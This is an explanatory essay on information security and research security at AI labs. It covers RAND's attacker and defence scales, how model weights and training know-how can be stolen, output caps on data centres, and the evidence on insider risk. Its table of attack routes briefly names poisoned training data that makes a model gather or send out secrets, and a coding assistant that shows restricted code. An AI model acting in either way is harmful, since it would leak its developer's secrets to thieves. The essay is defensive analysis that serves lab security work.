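# Information security, research security and the risk from people in collaborative AI labs

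## What information security and research security each protect

A collaborative AI lab is any organisation that does advanced AI research with outsiders working inside it, such as visiting academics at a company, doctoral students from abroad at a university, contractors, or staff on loan from a partner institute. Such a lab holds trained models, unpublished methods, data and researchers' knowledge that other people want. Two fields deal with protecting these, and a lab can do well at one while neglecting the other. Information security keeps unauthorised people away from systems and files. Research security deals with people and institutions that the lab has let in, or is about to let in, some of whom a rival or a foreign government may have planted, pressured or recruited.

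### Information security

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, alteration or destruction. Its three aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability. This usual definition comes from US law, and NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces it in its glossary entry *information security*.

Confidentiality means maintaining authorized restrictions on access to information and its disclosure. It fails when a hacker copies a trained model's file. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and includes being able to show that it is authentic. It fails when someone slips doctored examples into a model's training data. Availability means timely and reliable access for authorized users. It fails when criminals encrypt a lab's servers for ransom.

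The definition does not depend on the intruder's identity or motive, so a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service commit the same breach if they copy the same file.

### Research security

Research security is a looser term, and governments define it differently. The main American text is *National Security Presidential Memorandum* 33 (NSPM-33), which the White House issued in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It aims to protect US government-supported research from interference and exploitation by foreign governments while keeping American research open. It accuses some governments, naming China's, of exploiting open research environments to avoid the cost and risk of doing the research themselves. Its measures mostly concern people. Researchers must disclose outside funding and posts. Agencies must vet foreign visitors to government facilities and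 host them securely. Any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify that it runs a research security programme.

NSPM-33's section of definitions does not include "research security". The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US funding agency, defines the term in *Definitions* (2023), a list on its website of terms for carrying out the memorandum. Research security there means safeguarding research against misappropriation that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity (honest and verifiable methods), and interference by foreign governments.

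The G7 (2022), the group of seven large industrial democracies, uses a broader working definition, which covers theft by states, armed forces and their proxies, but also by "non-state actors and organized criminal activity". The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) lists three risks: the unwanted transfer of critical knowledge, for instance to a foreign army; malign influence, such as pressure that leads students and researchers to censor themselves; and the use of research to suppress fundamental rights. Only the first looks much like theft. A university whose visiting students are afraid to discuss certain subjects has a research security problem in the EU's sense even if nobody has taken anything.

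The texts also differ on whom to watch and who should do it. NSPM-33 names a country, while the EU text calls for "country-agnostic" policies because a fixed list could miss new threats. NSPM-33 works through federal agencies and the conditions they attach to funding. The EU text leaves the main responsibility with research organisations and asks governments to help them.

Neither text fits a private AI company very well. NSPM-33 counts company researchers as part of the research enterprise, but its duties attach mainly to federal money and federal facilities. The EU text defines a research performing organisation as a non-profit, and notes that companies face similar risks but have different needs and capacities. A company that builds its models with its own money therefore has to work out most of its research security for itself. The definitions also only partly cover the risk that a domestic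 competitor will hire the company's people for what they know. Such hiring harms the company, but whether it harms "national or economic security" is at least arguable.

### The two side by side

| | Information security | Research security |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Information and the systems that hold it | Ideas, unpublished results and know-how, and the independence of the work |
| From whom | Anyone who acts without authorisation | Governments, their proxies and others who work through staff, visitors, partners and funders |
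| Who is responsible | Security and IT staff, with the users of each system | Lab leadership, research offices, personnel departments and group heads, with advice from government |
| Typical tools | Access rights, encryption, software updates, logs, network monitoring | Background checks, disclosure of outside ties, checks on partners, travel rules, training |
| What failure looks like | A stolen file, altered data, a locked server; often a trace in a log | A method turns up in someone else's work; perhaps no trace at all |

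An invented case shows how much information security and research security can differ. A researcher from a university abroad comes to an AI company for six months. The company issues a laptop and an account with access to one project folder, which describes a new way of selecting training data. The visitor needs the folder for the work and reads it at a desk in the building during office hours. They copy nothing and send nothing home. In the fourth month, their former supervisor takes them to dinner and asks how things are going. The visitor explains the method in twenty minutes, and by the following spring the supervisor's group has a working version.

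Suppose the company's security team then goes through the records. Every login is valid, the visitor had permission to open every file they opened, and the volume of reading is ordinary. The data are unaltered and the servers never went down, so integrity and availability are intact. Confidentiality is harder to judge. The legal definition covers restrictions on access *and disclosure*, and the visitor had no authority to disclose the method, so by the letter of the definition confidentiality failed when the visitor disclosed it at dinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, likewise treats an insider with legitimate access who passes a secret to an unauthorised party as having acted without authorisation.

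The two fields differ less in their aims than in what they cover. Information security covers systems, and the dinner happened outside them. Research security might have prompted other checks. Before the visit, someone could have asked who pays for the supervisor's group and whether the visitor still owes it anything. On the first day, someone could have told the visitor which parts of the work to keep quiet about. The project lead could have asked whether the visitor needed the whole method or only a piece of it. Unlike a better firewall, each of these steps bears on what went wrong, though none would have made the leak impossible.

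The visitor in the story may also have meant no harm. Academics learn to explain their work to whoever asks a good question, and the definition of insider threat that NSF uses covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. If the supervisor has no tie to any government, it is doubtful that the American definition of research security covers the dinner, though the company has lost its lead either way.

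### Where they overlap, and why a lab can have one without the other

Both fields cover insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access, including visitors and contractors. The definition just mentioned describes the harm an insider can do in terms of the three aims of information security, applied to an organisation's people and buildings as well as its data. Each field also includes measures from the other. Under NSPM-33, a research security programme should include cyber security alongside foreign travel security and insider threat awareness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list new-hire screening and exit procedures among the defences for AI secrets, alongside encryption and network segmentation.

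Access control is the clearest shared tool. Letting only a project's members open its folder keeps out a hacker with a stolen password from another team, and it also limits how much any visitor can memorise and take away. Both fields also use insider programmes, though these focus more on digital activity. Their software tracks each account's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when it changes. It would probably detect a visitor downloading the whole code base at three in the morning, but it would not detect a visitor describing the work to someone over dinner.

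Information security and research security overlap only partly, so a lab can be strong in one and weak in the other. A company might patch its servers within hours and log everything, yet never have asked a visiting researcher who funds them. A university department might check every partner and source of money but keep its results on an old shared server that a criminal group abroad can open remotely. Money spent on one weakness does very little for the other. The skills also differ, and someone who can read a network log may not know how to spot an undisclosed second post in a CV.

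Research security seems to be applied less evenly than information security, at least in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils first science diplomacy strategy as research security risks rise* reports that the European Commission's monitor for 2025 found growing awareness of the risks but policies at very different stages across member states.

### Three kinds of lab and what outsiders can reach

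Company labs hold the most valuable assets, and outsiders work closest to them there. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) write in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that foreign employees in sensitive roles at the leading American companies can access powerful unreleased models, the files that make up those models, source code, and the procedures for evaluating the models. A visiting researcher who joins such a team may well see the same things. Even safety testing can expose sensitive information, since anyone testing whether a model helps with biological or cyber attacks sees whatever it produces.

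Companies also let outside evaluators test their models for catastrophic risks before release. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article in Compare the Cloud, covers a study of that access by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the study, calls the risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". They include leaks of intellectual property, tampering with the model, and exploitation by hackers working for states.

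Universities and national laboratories have more outsiders and usually less that a thief could sell immediately. Visitors can still reach valuable material there, including datasets, code, draft papers and the daily talk of a research group. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, reporting a warning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives the example of tools that detect misuse of AI. Someone who steals such a tool can study how to evade it. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), a summary of the same institute's work, adds that awareness of the risks varies across British universities, that academics have little incentive to follow the government's guidance, and that the pressure to publish discourages them from doing so.

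In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" and may need a licence. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, technology that arises from basic or applied research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy conditions. Non-exempt know-how can pass through access, training or collaboration, without anyone transferring a file. A university group often has exempt and non-exempt work in the same room, and a visitor may not know which is which.

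National laboratories differ from universities in that, where they are government facilities, NSPM-33 requires policies for controlling and tracking who enters and for evaluating research partnerships.

A joint international AI lab, which several governments would fund and staff together, remains a proposal. The nearest working precedent for its openness is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Staff and visiting users there may connect their own devices to the office network and run any software they think is relevant to their work, as long as they take responsibility for its security. CERN's computer security team expects attacks from amateurs, criminals, jealous colleagues and possibly states. The team reasons that people from all over the world work at CERN, and a state may find them easier to attack there than on a locked-down network at home. CERN's management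 has deliberately left some risks alone because fixing them would intrude too far on academic life or cost more than it saved. That choice is reasonable for a laboratory that, as its security team points out, is neither a bank nor a military site, but it would be harder to defend at a joint lab with a frontier AI model on its servers.

### What there is to steal, and who might try

Model weights and algorithmic insights are the two kinds of asset that matter most in all these places. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), treat them as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because that one file holds the result of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques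 and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. They can be in code, documents or someone's memory, so they are harder to secure than a file.

The 2024 report introduced two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied both to insights. The attacker scale runs from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5 and describes the effort behind a single operation.

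| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who typically operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
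| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The last two rows differ partly in frequency. The top states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 operations are for the handful of targets they care about most. A lab that expects state interest should therefore plan for OC4 operations as routine.

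Security level 1 should stop an OC1 attacker, level 2 an OC2 attacker, and so on. RAND writes WSL for the levels that protect weights and ISL for those that protect insights. A lab can choose different levels for the two, such as WSL4 and ISL2, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. The levels are based on expert judgement, not measurement. For the insight scale, RAND drew on twenty specialists, a workshop in May 2025, follow-up interviews and a literature search. RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND leaves each lab to decide which insights deserve which level.

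Insiders first appear on the scale at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates. An insider has far less money and technical skill than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND groups the two because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. ISL3 defences therefore include an insider programme, formal limits on who sees what, and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. CERN's office network, which allows personal devices on principle, would not meet that standard.

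The visitor who talked over dinner belongs in OC3 under this scheme, although the supervisor spent less than an OC1 budget to get the method. OC3 fits a lone insider better than one whom a foreign intelligence service has placed or recruited, because the latter also has the resources of OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this second kind of insider mainly at the top two levels. At ISL4, strict walls between projects should confine a planted employee to one body of information, though identifying the employee remains difficult. At ISL5, only people with a government clearance or an equivalent may work on the most sensitive insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call even that defence imperfect.

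## What a person can take away: weights and know-how

A lab that lets outsiders in has to know what they could take and how. They could take model weights, algorithmic insights, datasets, source code, records of failed experiments and details of the lab's own defences. A visitor could take some of these only as files, but could remember others.

### What it means to know about a model's weights

Model weights leave a lab as a file, over a network or on a storage device, so it is misleading to speak of an employee's "knowledge of model weights". A large model may have a trillion weights, which would take about 31,700 years to read aloud at one a second. Memorising a few pages of them would be useless, because the numbers only work together.

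A person may know which servers hold the weights file, which colleagues can access it, and how the alarms and access rules work. This information helps someone else steal the file, because an attacker who has it knows which servers to target and which people to bribe or threaten. But the lab can make much of this information useless after a leak by moving the file, changing the keys and removing access from people who no longer need it.

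A person may also know how the lab built the model. That knowledge is valuable even if nobody accesses the weights file. The lab cannot change it when a researcher leaves, and the training methods that researcher knows still work.

RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for designing and training a model, for improving it after the main training, and for running the finished model faster or more cheaply. They exclude raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. They include the methods a lab uses to select and clean its data, so a visitor who could never take a dataset out of the lab might still leave knowing how it was produced.

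### Six properties of an insight

Insights vary too much for general advice about guarding them to be very useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore describe each one by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table applies all six to a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain and to a complete training pipeline, the software that takes a model from raw data to finished product. The entries are plausible examples and were not measured.

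| Property | What it asks | A short training trick | A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information is there? | A few sentences, which one person can remember | Far too much to remember; someone has to copy files |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | A few researchers at first, then everyone who sets up training runs | Dozens of engineers, most of them working on one part |
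| Medium | Where is it? | In people's heads, chat messages and a line or two of a settings file | In a code repository, its documentation and its builders' memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Often not, if it leaves no mark on the model's behaviour | They see how good and fast the product is, but little of the engineering |
| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Probably, on any similar model | Poorly as a whole, because it fits one lab's hardware; parts may transfer well |
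| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | From weeks to years, depending on when others find it | The code ages with the hardware; the design may last longer |

A training trick is easier to carry out of a lab than model weights, but at first very few people know it, so few could leak it. That protection weakens as soon as the lab uses the trick in a real training run and more engineers can read the settings.

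The pipeline's size protects it less than one might expect, because its code, documentation and developers' knowledge can each leak separately. An engineer who spent two years on the pipeline cannot remember all of it, but remembers which parts made a difference and which ideas failed. That knowledge could help a skilled team elsewhere rebuild it sooner, though how much sooner is hard to say.

Some ideas become obvious when the product comes out, so keeping the general concept secret does little good after release. RAND's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. A technique that isn't visible in the product is more worth hiding, but if a rival gets it anyway, it probably won't be visible in the rival's model either, and the original lab may never find out about the leak.

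Shelf life determines how long a former employee remains a risk, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe transferability and shelf life as "not related to security". A departing researcher who knows only what will be common knowledge within months poses a much smaller risk than one who knows something that may stay secret for three years.

An insight's strategic value does not seem to be related to how easy it is to protect. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It changed the whole field, yet it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of where efficiency gains in language models came from, offers some support. At the scale of 2023's models, it traces most of the measured gain to two ideas that can each be stated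 in a sentence or two. The move to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, accounts for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which in effect counts doublings. Most of the rest comes from the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained them on.

### Twenty-two hours or two minutes

Stealing a model's weights means moving far more data than stealing the know-how behind it, as a rough calculation with illustrative figures shows. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a 1-terabyte file. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes a little over 22 hours. A 300-word training recipe is about 2 kilobytes of text, and 50,000 lines of pipeline code at 40 bytes each come to 2 megabytes.

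| | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits a second | Time to say aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours | About 31,700 years |
| Pipeline | 2 megabytes | About a sixth of a second | About 33 hours |
| Recipe | 2 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 2 minutes |

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), expected leading models to keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A lab can limit how much data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. For the model above, 10 gigabytes is one per cent of the file.

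The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the highest level of protection, calls for hardware that enforces such a cap. A cap enforced by hardware holds even when the lab's monitoring does not detect the theft.

If a lab set the cap so low that a terabyte would take a year to leave, the cap would still allow about 32 kilobytes a second. The pipeline would get out in just over a minute, and the recipe in less than a tenth of a second. Lowering the cap further would not help much, because any channel wide enough for ordinary email is wide enough for the recipe, and a person can also walk out of the building with the recipe without using any channel.

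Even for weights, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where it is not. Under the cap just described, a data centre could send its users about 1.4 million answers of 300 words a day, far fewer than a popular chatbot needs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the outgoing answers, which would let a lab tighten the cap because text compresses much better than weights do. In the most extreme version, the strongest model only answers narrow questions from a weaker one, which sits outside the strict limit and writes the full reply.

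At least one company, Anthropic, already uses these limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make their weights harder to steal. Neither measure protects what the researchers on those projects remember. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage drive, which is one reason RAND wants labs to keep weights on servers and off laptops even at a modest level of security.

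The pipeline is in between. It is small enough to fit under a cap, but someone has to copy it, and copying files can leave a record and set off an alarm. Taking the recipe may do neither. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point to a newer route, the lab's internal coding assistant. If it can read the whole code base, it may show a user a method that the user has no permission to see. The user only needs to read it, and may not realise that the answer came from a restricted project.

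### What each theft is worth

A stolen weights file is immediately useful. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than training took, and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), which they may be able to infer from the file. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and train it further for their own purposes.

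The file also gives the thief only one model, which goes out of date. Some of the developer's methods may be visible in the weights, but many will not be.

Unlike weights, know-how gives the receiver nothing to run on the first day, but it may improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. A rival who had obtained the core of this technique before researchers published it would have had no finished product. But they could have made any language model they were able to train much more usable and better at doing what people wanted, and they would have kept that advantage in each later generation.

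The description of RLHF above takes well under a minute to read aloud. A competent team could start work from it, but would still need a capable model to train, a large number of human comparisons and engineers to keep the training stable. RAND says more generally that a stolen recipe is of little use to someone without computing power, data and talent. Such a person might still sell it to a better-equipped buyer, or use it to fill a particular gap in their own knowledge.

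RAND uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example of better algorithms making up for limited hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several benchmarks, apparently with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, or less. Better methods explain at least part of that. But a small group with the same know-how and a few rented chips could not have done the same, because DeepSeek also had a lot of hardware. Its published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

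The same stolen secret is worth far more to a large lab than to a small one, because some techniques need scale before they help much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds the same pattern in real models. The innovations it tested gave a combined gain of about eight times at a very small scale. For models of 2023's size, the estimated gain is about 3,360 times.

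Whether stolen weights or stolen know-how does more damage depends on who receives it. A criminal gang would want the weights, since it could not train a leading model even with the know-how. A company or state programme that already has chips and good engineers could use both, but might well prefer the know-how because it will be building its own models anyway.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Theft accounts for only an unknown part of the difference, which also reflects training on the outputs of American models, reading blog posts about promising techniques, and picking up ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco.

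### How fast the know-how improves

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a figure for language models in which the requirement halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests on a single scale, estimates about six times a year. For frontier models, its central estimate is nine times, with a range of three to 40.

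The highest figure comes from a blog post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing power to date. One reader replied that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The objection is sound if the figure is meant to describe progress in the best methods. It does not affect the narrower point relevant here, that a latecomer with newer methods can match such a model with far less computing power.

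These estimates rest on models from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the "pretraining loss" of 13 of its models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both better methods and more computing power can lower the loss, so a faster fall does not translate directly into efficiency.

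Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives more direct testimony, quoted in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms.

At a mid-range estimate, better methods cut the cost of training a given model sixfold each year, so a training run that costs $600 million with this year's methods would cost $100 million with next year's. A rival who obtained those methods a year early would save five-sixths of the cost. This progress also reduces the value of stolen weights, because after a year anyone with current methods could train an equally good model for a sixth of the original cost.

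A good part of the know-how concerns data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency rose 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better model designs. The runs were tiny compared with those at a leading lab, where the proportions may differ. If they hold even roughly, a lab that guards its model designs but lets visitors talk freely about how it filters its data has its priorities wrong.

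### What a lab may want to share

This doesn't mean that a lab should keep everything secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which insights to protect. They say that some deserve protection because of their strategic importance or potential for harm, while labs could publish others to advance science and useful applications. The decision depends on what the insight makes possible, how likely others are to find it independently, and how fast one thinks AI should develop. They regard the choice between spreading and controlling methods that improve AI in general as highly contested. A collaborative lab has a further reason to publish, since academics have little reason to visit if they are never allowed to write about their work.

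In late 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, because naming the topic of a small enough insight gives away much of it.

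McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, writing that revealing what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

A month later Anthropic was more open about other numbers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's pretraining loss curve, which labs rarely share. McCandlish disclosed the scale of the training runs on the same day and, IT之家 reports, accepted that this hurt Anthropic's competitive position. The stated reasons were that outsiders had been overestimating the computing power behind Claude, and that rules which apply only above 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. Anthropic had now told the public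 roughly how large its runs were and how quickly the results were improving, but not which methods were responsible. METR's reviewers, who do not work for Anthropic, had seen much of the evidence that the public could not.

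## Are people the weakest point? The evidence

Security professionals often call people the weakest point of any defence. A lab that believes this may spend its next million dollars on background checks and travel rules rather than better network monitoring, so it should check the evidence first.

The claim that people are the weakest point could mean three things, and a lab could accept one while rejecting the others. People may be the easiest way in, so that tricking, paying or befriending a researcher would take an attacker less effort than breaking into a server. They may be the most likely cause of loss, so that most stolen secrets leave through a person. Or they may be the hardest part to fix, so that the risk from people remains after the lab has closed every technical hole it can find. Expert opinion and staged attacks can help show whether people are the easiest way in, but only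 a count of real incidents could settle whether they are the most likely cause of loss.

The word "people" also needs a narrower definition. A more useful one is that a loss came through people when someone with access took or passed on a secret, or when an attacker got the secret by deceiving, paying or pressuring such a person. This includes an engineer who sells a file and one who types a password into a fake login page. If an engineer leaves a database open to the internet, that counts as a technical failure. Counting every human mistake would leave the claim that people are the weakest point close to empty, since people also wrote every piece of faulty software.

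### How RAND questioned its experts

The most detailed support for the claim comes from the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that produced the insight security levels. Ten of its twenty specialists met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time.

Participants received a worksheet two weeks before the workshop. For each attack route, they answered yes or no to whether an attacker of a given class could feasibly use it and whether a lab could counter it. RAND pooled the answers, converted them to scores from 1 to 5, and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders'. A large gap suggested that a draft security level was too weak or too strong, and RAND adjusted it. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews, and RAND later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on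 the draft.

RAND does not give the formula for the conversion. If the conversion was linear, a route that no expert thought feasible would score 1, one that every expert thought feasible would score 5, and one with 15 yes votes out of 20 would score 4. Such a score measures how widely the experts agreed that an attack was possible. It is weak evidence of how easy or common the attack is, because an expert who thought bribery barely possible and one who thought it trivial would both have answered yes.

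The final list has 44 routes in nine categories. RAND took 38 from its 2024 work on model weights and added six for algorithmic insights.

| Category | Routes | An example | New routes for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that the lab has not updated | None |
| Misusing real credentials | 3 | A fake login page | None |
| Breaking the access control system | 2 | A flaw in the encryption | None |
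| Going around the access control system | 2 | A wrongly configured database | None |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A coding assistant that shows restricted code | Poisoned training data that makes a model gather or send out secrets |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery | Former employees; elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation) |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | A tapped phone line | Watching or listening from outside; hidden devices inside |
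| Physical access | 9 | A laptop stolen from a hotel room | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | A tampered software package | None |

Five of the six additions exploit what researchers remember, say aloud or have on their screens. These routes matter much less for weights, because a terabyte of data is too much to memorise, say aloud or show on a screen.

### What the experts thought

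Participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. They worried about recruited spies and about employees who give away information in casual conversation, at conferences or at parties. RAND reports that the experts "overwhelmingly agreed" that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks to insights.

The experts also rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1 amateurs. RAND's examples are exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) and compromised software packages. The former-employee route can require no technical skill and little money, as when an engineer at a rival company takes a former colleague to lunch for perhaps $60.

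But the same list only partly supports the claim. Former employees and social engineering involve an attacker targeting a person. Exposed credentials and misconfigured systems mostly result from carelessness, and a poisoned package can arrive through a routine software update. RAND attributes the success of these routes mainly to "human and process failures on the defender's side", a much broader category than disloyal or talkative staff.

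At least one staged test supports the view that looking and listening are easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired hackers tried to pick up sensitive information by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment did not focus on AI labs, and a glimpsed spreadsheet is worth less than a training method. But unlike the workshop ratings, it measured what people did.

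### How much the ratings can bear

RAND chose the panel, which was small, at twenty people. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Background evidently affected some of the answers. Some experts from ordinary cyber security doubted that physical protections such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth their high cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought the measures essential against states. A panel with twice as many former intelligence officers might have produced different security levels.

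The scores are hard to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe yes-or-no answers converted to five points in one chapter, and experts rating each route from 1 to 5 in another. They say the full scores are in an appendix, but it contains none. Readers can see that human intelligence ranked first, but not by how much.

More importantly, the ratings are judgements about what could happen. RAND searched the literature for documented espionage and supply-chain cases, and it gives a real example or a laboratory demonstration for most of the 44 routes. These examples show that a route has worked at least once, but not how often it works or how often anyone tries it.

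The ratings are also getting old. RAND held the workshop in May 2025 and, according to its publication page, released the study on 20 July 2026. Between those dates, AI became much better at finding software flaws, which probably made technical attacks easier relative to attacks through people.

The evidence from a second exercise is more mixed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls insiders one of the most significant risks for the theft of weights. Yet when 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible security projects for importance, government-supported background checks for lab staff scored 24.20 and did not reach the top ten. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and code while a computer is processing them, scored 42.73.

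The gap is smaller than it looks because Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' marks so that a 5 counted for 100 points and a 4 for only 10. On a panel of ten, two people moving from 4 to 5 would add 18 points to the average, which is nearly the whole gap. Background checks also scored 0.48 on cost-effectiveness, against 0.02 for confidential computing. This measure divides importance by the effort required and by one more than the number of existing projects. An expert can think that insiders are a grave threat but doubt that background checks would catch them.

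This second exercise isn't fully independent of the first either, since three RAND researchers worked on both. But it shows that experts who accept the danger from insiders may still want to spend the money on hardware.

### What the public record contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so past cases can't show whether people are the most likely cause of such losses. The report does mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

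That finding covers nothing after December 2025. In October 2026, the security firm Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its model weights.

The field's best-known cases about know-how and other trade secrets involve insiders. A court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets, and xAI has sued over what departing staff allegedly took. Court news alone could easily give the impression that insiders are the main problem.

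Court cases are a biased sample, though. An employee who copies files is easy to identify, and the employer's logs may show which files they copied and when. They can then be arrested and publicly charged. A hacking group that works for a foreign state is beyond the reach of the police and tries to leave no trace. The victim may never notice the attack, or may not disclose it. The flaws such groups use can also stay secret for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND estimate that an average of 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer finding an unknown flaw and an outsider disclosing it.

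A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose insiders and state hackers each stole secrets from AI labs ten times in five years. If the public learned of half the insider thefts and a tenth of the hacks, the record would show five insider thefts and one hack. Someone who counted only these cases would think insiders were five times as dangerous, even though both groups stole equally often.

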